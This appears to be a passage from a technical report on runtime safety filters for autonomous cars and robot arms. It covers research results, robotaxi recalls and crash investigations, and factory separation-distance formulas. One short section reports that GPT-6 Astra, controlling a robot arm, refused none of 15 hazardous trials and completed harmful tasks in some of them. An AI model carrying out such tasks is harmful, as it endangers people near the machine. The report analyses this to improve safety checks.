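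The fallback, full braking, has a similar weakness. Of the 1,241 emergency-braking steps described earlier, 808 had no permitted command, and in 276 of those the gap fell below the required minimum, although the car never collided. Zhou and colleagues note that their safety argument also requires the fallback to satisfy the constraint, which full braking does not always do. They therefore report the safety they measured without claiming to guarantee it.

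### What designers gain by accepting a small risk

A designer can also loosen a worst-case limit by accepting a small probability that the looser limit is wrong. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) calculates the gain for two vehicles driving in a platoon at 60 to 80 km/h. A learned model estimates the grip under the front vehicle. Good grip is the dangerous condition here because it lets the front vehicle stop sooner. The worst-case design therefore assumes a friction coefficient of 1.1 and requires an average gap of 14.7 m if the rear vehicle reacts within 0.1 s.

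The simplest adaptive design uses the model's estimate when that estimate is certain enough and otherwise assumes the worst case, which reduces the average distance to 12.6 m. If the model supplies a full probability distribution, the software can choose a friction value that the true one is very unlikely to exceed, and the distance falls to 10.6 m. Accepting more risk while a driver is supervising reduces it by only another 0.3 m. The total reduction is 4.3 m, or 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, the reduction is still 4.3 m, but only 13% of the longer distance.

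The study cannot show whether the shorter distances are safe, because the accepted risk is one of its inputs. Groß and colleagues assume a frequency for each kind of weather and a roughly normal distribution for the estimation errors. They do not specify how errors at successive moments depend on each other. A model that gets a road surface wrong will probably get it wrong again a moment later, so a one-in-a-million error could last for many control cycles.

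The same problem affects a more recent result that looks very strong. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) uses 10,000 samples of the acceleration of the car ahead to estimate how hard it might brake. Of 10,000 simulated ten-second trials, 99.97% met the safety criterion, compared with a required 85%. Without a correction for the limited number of samples, only 52% did.

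A trial met the criterion if at least 80% of the 0.1-second windows that began safely also stayed safe, so the 99.97% is not the probability that the car stays safe. But a violation was far from a crash, because the rule required a gap of 20 m plus half a metre for each metre per second of closing speed.

On average, the filter allowed for the car ahead braking at 2.1 m/s², while a worst-case filter would have allowed for 8 m/s². Its upper limit on the car's own acceleration was therefore 5.9 m/s² higher at the same speeds and distance. This figure reflects the difference between the two braking assumptions and does not measure travel time saved. The simulation drew a new acceleration for the car ahead every hundredth of a second, independently of the previous one. Braking exceeded 2.1 m/s² in fewer than one step in a hundred, and usually for only one step at a time. A real emergency stop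 from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² lasts 2.5 s, or 250 consecutive steps. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover such sequences. Their bound also stays fixed during a drive, so it reflects the collected data and not the current conditions.

### What a robot arm does after a refusal

For robot arms, the fallback can matter more than the exact form of the limit. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object can short-circuit the battery if it is close to both terminals at once, but being close to only one is harmless. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, controlled the arm, and a filter checked each movement. Most comparisons used 192 runs with the same starting conditions for each version. Cao and colleagues counted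 a hazard whenever the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

The table shows what happened when the filter refused movements that would bring the object within 20 mm of both terminals, and only the fallback varied:

| After a refusal | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Movements refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
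| Correct the command as little as possible | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Search for a permitted command near the original | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding position made the arm fail most of its tasks, probably because the model kept outputting the movement that the filter had just blocked. The two small corrections preserved task success but left many of the hazards, because they kept the object close to the edge of the forbidden region. This is a concern for safety filters, which usually pick the safe command closest to the original. However, the study's corrections were approximate and had no safety proof. The filter's limit and the hazard threshold were also both 20 mm, which left no room for error. A margin between the two would probably have improved the results of the small corrections.

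The choice of rule mattered much less. Cao and colleagues compared the rule about both terminals with a simpler one that keeps the object away from each terminal separately. With a 5 mm margin, hazards remained in 31% of runs under the two-terminal rule and 8% under the simpler rule. When the margin was 20 mm for the two-terminal rule and 10 mm for the simpler one, hazards remained in 1.6% of runs under each. An object that reaches both terminals has to approach one first, so the simpler rule catches the same runs.

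Margins that worked for one object did not always work for another. When a second version of the model carried a bowl, the simpler rule with its 10 mm margin reduced hazards only from 9.4% to 6.2% of runs. This result is a reason to adapt the margin to the load, although the study tested only margins that stayed fixed during a run.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) had much better results with stopping in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They tested a real Franka arm controlled by learned models that generate several movements at a time. Their filter keeps the arm on its intended path but slows or stops it when a person could get in the way. In one task, the arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. In the others, it took blocks from a person's hand or put a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face.

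The limit in these tests depends on the situation. During sorting, the arm must be still whenever contact is possible. When it takes a block from a hand, it may touch the hand lightly, with an energy of up to 0.265 J if the hand can move away and 0.014 J if the arm could trap it. For the fork, which might hit an eye, the limit is 0.001 J. If the arm strikes with an effective mass of 5 kg, these energies correspond to speeds of about 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 m/s.

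Across 30 runs for each combination of task and model, the arm completed 80% of its tasks with the filter and 79% without it. The unfiltered arm violated the safety condition in 56% of time steps and at least once in every run, while the filtered arm never violated it. The condition compares the areas that the arm and the person could reach, so a violation does not mean that they touched. Because the filter enforces this same condition, the absence of violations shows that the filter worked as designed but is weaker evidence about whether its model of people is right.

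The filter that stays on the path completed 80% of the sorting runs, while a barrier-function filter completed 43%. The barrier-function filter steered the arm away from the person into positions missing from the model's training data, and the model often failed to recover. Stopping works in the sorting task because a person's hand eventually moves away and the arm can continue. The battery terminals in Cao's tests never move, so an arm that stops in front of them may never resume. Römer and colleagues say their method is meant for moving obstacles and that fixed ones would require a new plan.

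The two versions of the language-conditioned filter by Tabbara and colleagues use different fallback actions. The slow version stays close to the proposed action, and the battery tests suggest that this may leave the arm too near the hazard. The fast version substitutes the filter's own preferred action, which the sorting tests suggest may confuse the model.

### A question before the first movement

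Another kind of check evaluates the whole task before the arm moves. In an October 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm in 15 hazardous trials. It refused none and completed the harmful task in 27% of them. A question asked before the first movement would have stopped all 15, and the same question flagged none of 15 harmless trials.

The result is encouraging for such a simple check, but the sample is small. A check that misses 18% of hazardous tasks would still have about a 5% chance of catching 15 out of 15, and the same calculation applies to false alarms. The check also runs once per task, not once per action, so it could stop an arm from starting a dangerous job but would not detect someone reaching into the workspace after the arm has begun a harmless one.

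### Missed hazards, false interventions and lost work

The studies define danger and useful work so differently that their results do not give a ranking:

| Study | Hazards missed | Interventions | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 of 54 emergency stops failed; 10 of 54 with dry-road limits | Not counted | 44 km/h on snow, 59 km/h on a dry road |
| Zhou and colleagues | 138 of 2,400 drives broke the gap rule; 25 with the worst-case check | 6.6% of commands; 8.0% with the worst-case check | Slightly less smooth than with the worst-case check |
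| Lee and colleagues | 3 of 10,000 trials failed a criterion that tolerates some violations | Not separated into justified and false | Acceleration limit 5.9 m/s² above the worst-case limit |
| Groß and colleagues | Not measured, because the risk is an input | Not measured | Following distance 10.4 m instead of 14.7 m |
| Cao and colleagues, with retreat | 1.6% of runs; 26.9% without a filter | 2.0% of movements | 42.7% of tasks completed; 44.8% without a filter |
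| Römer and colleagues | No violations; 56% of time steps without a filter | Not counted | 80% of tasks completed; 79% without a filter |

The studies are weakest on false interventions. None reports the share of safe proposals that the check interrupted, which is the measure Or proposed. The share of all commands that a check changed can be low either because the check is precise or because it misses hazards, so it can't replace that measure.

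Cao and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They recorded the unfiltered arm in several layouts and calculated which movements each rule would have blocked. With a 20 mm margin, the rule about both terminals would have blocked 0.2% of movements and the simpler rule 10.9%. Nearly all the additional movements would have been blocked wrongly, because the object was close to only one terminal. They also tried a monitor that reacts to contact. It intervened on 9.7% of movements without reducing the hazards, and it prevented 17 tasks from being completed while enabling the completion of two others.

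Comparing task completion with the filter on and off can also miss losses caused by the software that prepares trajectories for the filter. In Römer's simulations, the learned model completed 91% of its tasks with its usual controller but 70% with this software, even when the filter never intervened. Turning the filter on made little further difference, so most of the loss came from preparing the arm's movements for checking.

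### Rare events, shared faults and changing behaviour

With no failures in 54 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.4%, at 95% confidence, even if the runs were all independent. Zhou's 2,400 drives total about 33 hours, while the estimate cited earlier was 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. An hour of staged emergencies gives more evidence about safety than an hour of ordinary driving, but only for the kinds of emergency the researchers thought of.

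The simulations also leave out most sensor faults. Cao and colleagues, like Zhou's team, gave their filter exact data in most tests, then added errors that stayed constant during each run. With the simpler rule, independent errors of typically 20 mm in the two terminal positions raised the share of runs with a hazard from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error half as large, typically 10 mm, in the size of the carried object raised the share to 12.0%, because it made the distances to both terminals wrong in the same direction. In Yang's design, one camera image supplies both the friction value and the visibility score, so a single misleading image could loosen both limits.

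People may also change their behaviour in response to a check. In the driving tests, the cars ahead did not react to the car behind. On a real road, another driver might move into the 48 m gap that Yang's car leaves at night, and Yang's car would have to drop back again. The people in Römer's sorting tests worked next to a real arm, but only for short runs. Someone who works beside it for months and learns that it always stops might reach in front of it more often.

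None of these tests lasted long enough to show the effects of wear and drift. The driving runs took between ten seconds and about a minute and a half, and a successful sorting run took about half a minute. Over months of use, brakes wear, lenses get dirty and sensors shift in their mounts, so a margin that was large enough at first may become too small. For example, Yang's table gives every wet road a friction coefficient of 0.4, which could be too high for a car with worn tyres.

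## Self-driving cars on public roads: recalls and crash investigations

Robotaxis have driven on public roads for years, in conditions that researchers did not choose, whereas simulated and laboratory tests last minutes. Most of the evidence from this driving comes from recall filings, crash investigations and the companies' own publications. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and provide a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update or a ban on certain trips, so a recall may not require taking the car to a workshop.

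### Waymo's validation layer

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a runtime check in which a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that a generative model proposes. Waymo's August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, adds that this layer also uses AI. It tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says the check is needed because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road can't start over after a mistake.

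The arrangement resembles Simplex, but in Simplex the trusted part is simple enough to verify. Waymo's layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. A learned check may recognise dangers that a formula for following distance would miss, but proving anything about it is much harder. The physical limits could still be ordinary code that is proved separately. Waymo does not explain how it combines the learned and fixed parts.

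It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the same large model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model misreads a row of traffic cones, the planner and the check may both be wrong. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so one blinded sensor is less likely to disable the whole system. This doesn't help when the sensors work but the shared model misinterprets their data.

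Waymo uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so it uses them only to provide hints to the faster software.

Neither post gives the limits or describes how they change with weather and visibility. The posts also leave out how long a check takes, how often it rejects a trajectory and what the car does after a rejection. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate any of the three measures that Or proposed. Even less is public about some competitors. Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. A system built on such a network could still run a separate check on those commands.

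### Driving slowly into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially impassable water and proceeded at reduced speed. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. It followed severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

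The car detected the hazard but responded in the wrong way. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance and makes aquaplaning less likely, but it does not change the water's depth. If the water might be too deep, the car needs a rule against entering it without evidence that the road is passable. An adaptive limit that only lowers the maximum speed cannot provide this. However, cameras and lidar reveal little about depth, so a strict rule might make the car stop in front of harmless puddles.

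If the validation layer tests every trajectory, as Waymo states, it must have approved the one that led into the water. The filing has no information about the layer, so it is unclear whether the layer lacked a rule about standing water or had one that allowed cars to enter it at low speed.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not require the cars to judge the water's depth. Koopman and colleagues similarly advise assuming ice after freezing rain even when no sensor has detected any. The restriction keeps cars off some roads that turn out to be dry, and it offers little protection against a flood that no forecast predicts, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May. Its first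 report did not include one, so NHTSA asked for an amended report.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The next recall concerned roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

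Waymo says the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults need different repairs, because better perception would help with the first, but the second could occur even if the car identified every cone correctly.

Ranking the safety rules is difficult because a car in traffic may be unable to satisfy them all. Corsi and colleagues could guarantee that an allowed action existed only because their obstacles were stationary. On a freeway, a vehicle may stop ahead of a robotaxi while cones close the lane beside it. The robotaxi should stay out of the closed lane if it can brake in time, but otherwise that lane, if empty, may be the safest place to go. A fixed ranking that puts the nearest moving hazard first would send the car through the cones in both cases.

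Waymo's update made its cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This tightens a limit on speed before the car has confirmed a construction zone, so it could reduce harm when recognition is uncertain. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

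The incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. According to The Machine Record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles described three cars entering construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another trying to get past a Highway Patrol car during a traffic break.

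In a traffic break, a patrol car holds back all the traffic behind it, for example so that workers can clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that as well. The shoulder may have been clear, so a check based on distance and braking could have approved the manoeuvre, even though the patrol car's movement meant that it was dangerous to pass.

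California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a new recall. As of 30 November, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo had no permanent remedy.

Rivers puts the size of this recall at 4,488 vehicles, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. The lower figure matches the one in the June filing, so someone may have carried it over by mistake.

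### Stopping correctly and starting too soon

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because of a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled the car to stop and that it stopped completely at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

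This collision clearly illustrates a loophole, because the car dropped the limit imposed by the officer's signal when it lost sight of the officer, although the hazard was still there. To close the loophole, the software would have to keep the order to stop in force until it had positive evidence that the order no longer applied, such as a signal to proceed. It would also need a rule for an officer who leaves without giving that signal, since the car may otherwise block the intersection indefinitely. That rule could not simply cancel the order after a couple of seconds, because a passing lorry could then cause the same crash again.

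A similar fault appeared with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights had gone out. Waymo's description of the defect mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so another rule may have conflicted with the instruction to wait. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

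In both cases, the cars could detect the reason to stop, but there was a fault in how they determined that it no longer applied. A test that measured only whether a car stopped for an officer or a bus would have missed this fault.

### Poor visibility that goes unnoticed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a "degradation detection" system, which is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras. The driver must then take over, so the warning has to come early.

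In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In the crashes NHTSA examined, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In many of them, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Reuters reported in Malay Mail that NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more.

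The braking formula shows why a late warning helps so little. Suppose glare reduces the distance at which a car can detect a stationary vehicle to 30 m. On a dry road, with the half-second delay used earlier, the car can stop in time from about 65 km/h. If a driver has to notice the warning and brake, that might take another two seconds, and the highest safe speed falls to about 35 km/h. At 90 km/h, the car travels 50 m in those two seconds, so it would hit the vehicle before the driver touched the brake. The system therefore has to recognise the glare and slow the car before an obstacle appears.

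Tesla developed an update to its degradation detection that, by the company's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. The published figures do not include how many unnecessary warnings the update would add. According to Jalopnik, NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

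The latest step known in detail came on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 information requests with a deadline of 12 August. One concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us", according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Electrek. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

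Radar might help in two ways. Glare and dust hardly affect it, so it could detect the vehicle ahead when a camera cannot. A disagreement between the two sensors would also be a sign that one had failed, whereas a camera-only system has to detect from its own images that something is missing. A second sensor can also cause false interventions, for example if it reports an obstacle where there is none. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2021 that cameras had become so good that radar was only adding noise, but this argument does not apply to the nine crashes, which involved conditions in which cameras could not see.

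A supervising driver may fail at the same time as the software. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a four-lane closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. If his account is true, FSD failed to avoid the closure and he was not awake to intervene. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about Tesla's software.

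### The cost of braking

A more cautious check brakes more often, which can injure people too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tests its software in modified Toyota Highlanders. Its drivers said that in July 2026 these cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something on the road. One employee said the whole system sometimes shuts down, which also causes abrupt braking.

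Not all of these injuries came from false interventions. One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. The braking may well have been right, and braking later could have done far more harm. The figure of 24 also excludes anyone hurt in other vehicles, and without the distance driven it doesn't give an injury rate.

The danger to traffic behind depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a robotaxi and the car 25 m behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s. The robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react before also braking at 8 m/s². The cars collide with a speed difference of 12 m/s. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead and the driver behind responds as before, the gap never falls below about 19 m. A designer can therefore have the car brake gently while the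 evidence of an obstacle is weak and harder as the evidence improves, but if the obstacle is real, the gentle braking leaves less distance in which to stop.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an "other" object. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing.

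The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 s before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay after such a detection, called action suppression, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually and sound an alarm for the safety driver. With 0.2 s left, it sounded the alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The safety driver was not watching the road, and the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

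The car was travelling at about 19 m/s when the delay began, roughly 22 m before the collision. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed from about 17 m/s to 8 m/s and the car's kinetic energy at impact by around four fifths, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. The rule against braking hard for an unavoidable collision prevented this reduction. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, so the safety driver was the only independent check.

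### Fallbacks that cause harm

A car that stops to avoid one danger may create another. On 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry struck it and pushed it into another. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that both Tesla drivers died and that Tesla's filings recorded a speed of zero with driver assistance verified as engaged.

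Nobody outside Tesla can tell from these records why the cars stopped. The company withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), the records also don't show whether the older Autopilot or FSD was in use. The possible causes include phantom braking, a medical emergency and a driver who had fallen asleep. If the software braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, this was a false intervention. If it stopped because the driver did not respond, its fallback may have worked as designed, and the fault would be in treating a live freeway lane as a safe state.

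The opposite fallback, leaving the lane, caused serious harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. The software was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact.

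A self-driving car should clear the lane after a minor scrape but stay still if a person is under it. The software could do either, but it chose the wrong response because its state estimate was wrong. A simple test that required positive evidence that nobody was near the wheels before the car moved might have kept it in place, but would also have left some robotaxis stopped in traffic after harmless bumps. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still in a crash like this one.

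### What crash rates and recalls measure

Waymo's own figures are very favourable. In December 2025, after well over 100 million miles of driverless travel, it claimed that its cars had serious-injury crashes at less than a tenth the rate of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times cites Waymo's data from 170 million miles as showing that the company's cars were 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. By November 2026, according to Rivers, the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

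All these numbers come from the company and depend on which human drivers it uses for comparison. A fair comparison needs similar roads, traffic and weather, and the same definition of a crash. Differences in reporting probably matter less for serious injuries than for minor damage, because a serious injury is likely to leave a police or hospital record whether or not a human was driving. An advantage this large would also be hard to explain by reporting differences alone.

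Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to assess their rate of fatal crashes. The estimate of 440 million km quoted earlier assumes that the cars cause no such crashes. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 320 million km, spread over several versions of its software. An overall rate can also hide poor driving in rare conditions such as freeway roadworks.

None of these figures measures the effect of the runtime check alone. Suppose one car's planner proposes a dangerous trajectory every 10,000 km and its check stops 99% of them. Another car has no check, but its planner proposes a dangerous trajectory only once every million km. If every dangerous trajectory that gets through causes a crash, both cars crash once every million km. Waymo's results also depend on its sensors, maps, remote assistance and decisions about where and when not to drive. For example, the weather restrictions after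 the flood may have prevented crashes without the validation layer rejecting any trajectories.

Recalls have the opposite weakness, because they show that failures happened but not how often. At the half a million trips a week that Waymo reported in spring, its cars would have made almost three million trips in the 40 days that included the eleven closed-lane incidents, or roughly 260,000 trips per incident. The rate for freeway trips is higher, because only some trips use a freeway, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. The eleven incidents would not appear in any crash statistics, although construction workers might reasonably consider each one a serious failure.

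The number of recalls is also a poor way to compare companies. Waymo owns its cars and can search their records for similar incidents, while Tesla told NHTSA that its data did not allow it to identify crashes uniformly. A company that looks harder for faults may therefore file more recalls even if its cars are safer. Filings also describe how the whole car behaved, and neither the flood filing nor the June filing shows whether the action check received a wrong state estimate, lacked a rule or applied one that was too loose.

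A company could measure the check itself by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed each trajectory that the check refused on the road. This would separate many of the necessary refusals from the false ones, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved. To find missed hazards, the company could examine the trajectories that the check approved shortly before a crash or a closed-lane incident. Waymo already has simulators that reproduce how other traffic reacts, and software that searches its driving records for undesirable behaviour. It would still have to publish the results, separated by road type and weather.

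## Industrial robots in factories: separation distances and bypassed safeguards

A factory owner controls the floor, the lighting and who may enter the building, so a robot arm faces far fewer surprises than a robotaxi. The traditional safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the arm when someone opens it. Two established alternatives let people work close to a moving arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure anyone. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and the robot standard ISO 10218 describe both methods.

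Speed and separation monitoring is an adaptive limit that factories already use, because the speed it allows depends on where people are.

### Calculating the protective distance

The check compares the gap between the person and the arm with a protective distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from the specification:

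protective distance = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

Sₕ is how far a person could walk towards the arm before it stops. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is within half a metre. Sᵣ is how far the arm moves during its reaction time, and Sₛ is its braking distance. The intrusion distance C allows for a hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Zᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

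Suppose an arm with a top speed of 2 m/s reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², and the position errors are 10 cm for the person and 1 cm for the robot. For a flat sensing field, C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness of the thinnest object the sensor reliably detects. With d = 40 mm, C is about 0.21 m.

| Term | Fixed limit, arm always assumed to move at 2 m/s | Adaptive limit, arm measured at 0.5 m/s |
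|---|---|---|
| Sₕ, person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.32 m |
| Sᵣ, arm's movement before braking | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Sₛ, braking distance | 0.40 m | 0.03 m |
| C, intrusion | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Z_d, person's position error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Zᵣ, robot's position error | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Total | 1.72 m | 0.72 m |

Under the fixed limit, the arm must stop whenever someone comes within 1.72 m, even if it is moving slowly. The adaptive limit lets it keep working at 0.5 m/s with a person a metre away. The same formula allows up to 1 m/s at that distance, but requires the arm to stop if the person comes within about half a metre.

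The shorter distance is safe only if the arm cannot speed up before the check reacts. If the arm accelerated at 5 m/s² during the 0.1 s reaction time, it would reach 1 m/s, and the protective distance would be 0.98 m. The check must either block the acceleration or use the longer distance.

Errors in the inputs can easily make the calculated separation distance too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, gives a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and error in the person's measured position. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s and within 5 cm. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which raises the separation distance to 0.436 m. The assumed reaction time of 4 ms is two cycles of the arm's control loop, so any sensor delay would add to that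 time.

### Why this limit can adapt safely

The formula has only a few inputs, and engineers can bound each one before the arm goes into service. They can measure the stopping distance at different speeds and test how quickly the sensor reacts.

The gap between a person and the robot also changes gradually, whereas road friction can change suddenly. In 10 ms, a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 1.6 cm closer, which the formula already allows for. But if someone stepped out from behind a pillar one metre from an arm moving at 2 m/s, the arm might not stop in time. The sensors must therefore cover every approach, or the check must treat any area they don't cover as possibly occupied.

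*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two working factory cells that use a laser scanner. The arm stands still when someone is in the inner protective field and runs at normal speed when the outer warning field is clear. Between the two boundaries, the permitted speed rises linearly with distance. This rule is simpler than some alternatives and easy for a safety assessor to understand.

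A safety-rated scanner has to detect its own faults and stop the arm when it finds one. It doesn't need to recognise people, because the arm stops for any object in the scanner's field. The arm therefore won't keep moving because a worker was mistaken for a trolley, but it will also stop for trolleys.

The assumed 1.6 m/s is a walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m instead of 0.8 m in the half second that the arm needs to react and stop from 2 m/s. The other allowances in the example total 0.32 m, which would not cover the extra 0.7 m.

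### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting suits tasks in which people work too close to the arm to keep a protective distance. The contact energy is half the arm's effective mass times the square of its speed. The effective mass depends on the positions of the arm's joints, because only part of the arm's weight acts at the point of contact.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg for their arm in one test. The table combines this figure with some of the energy limits they used:

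| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge against a hand that can move away | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

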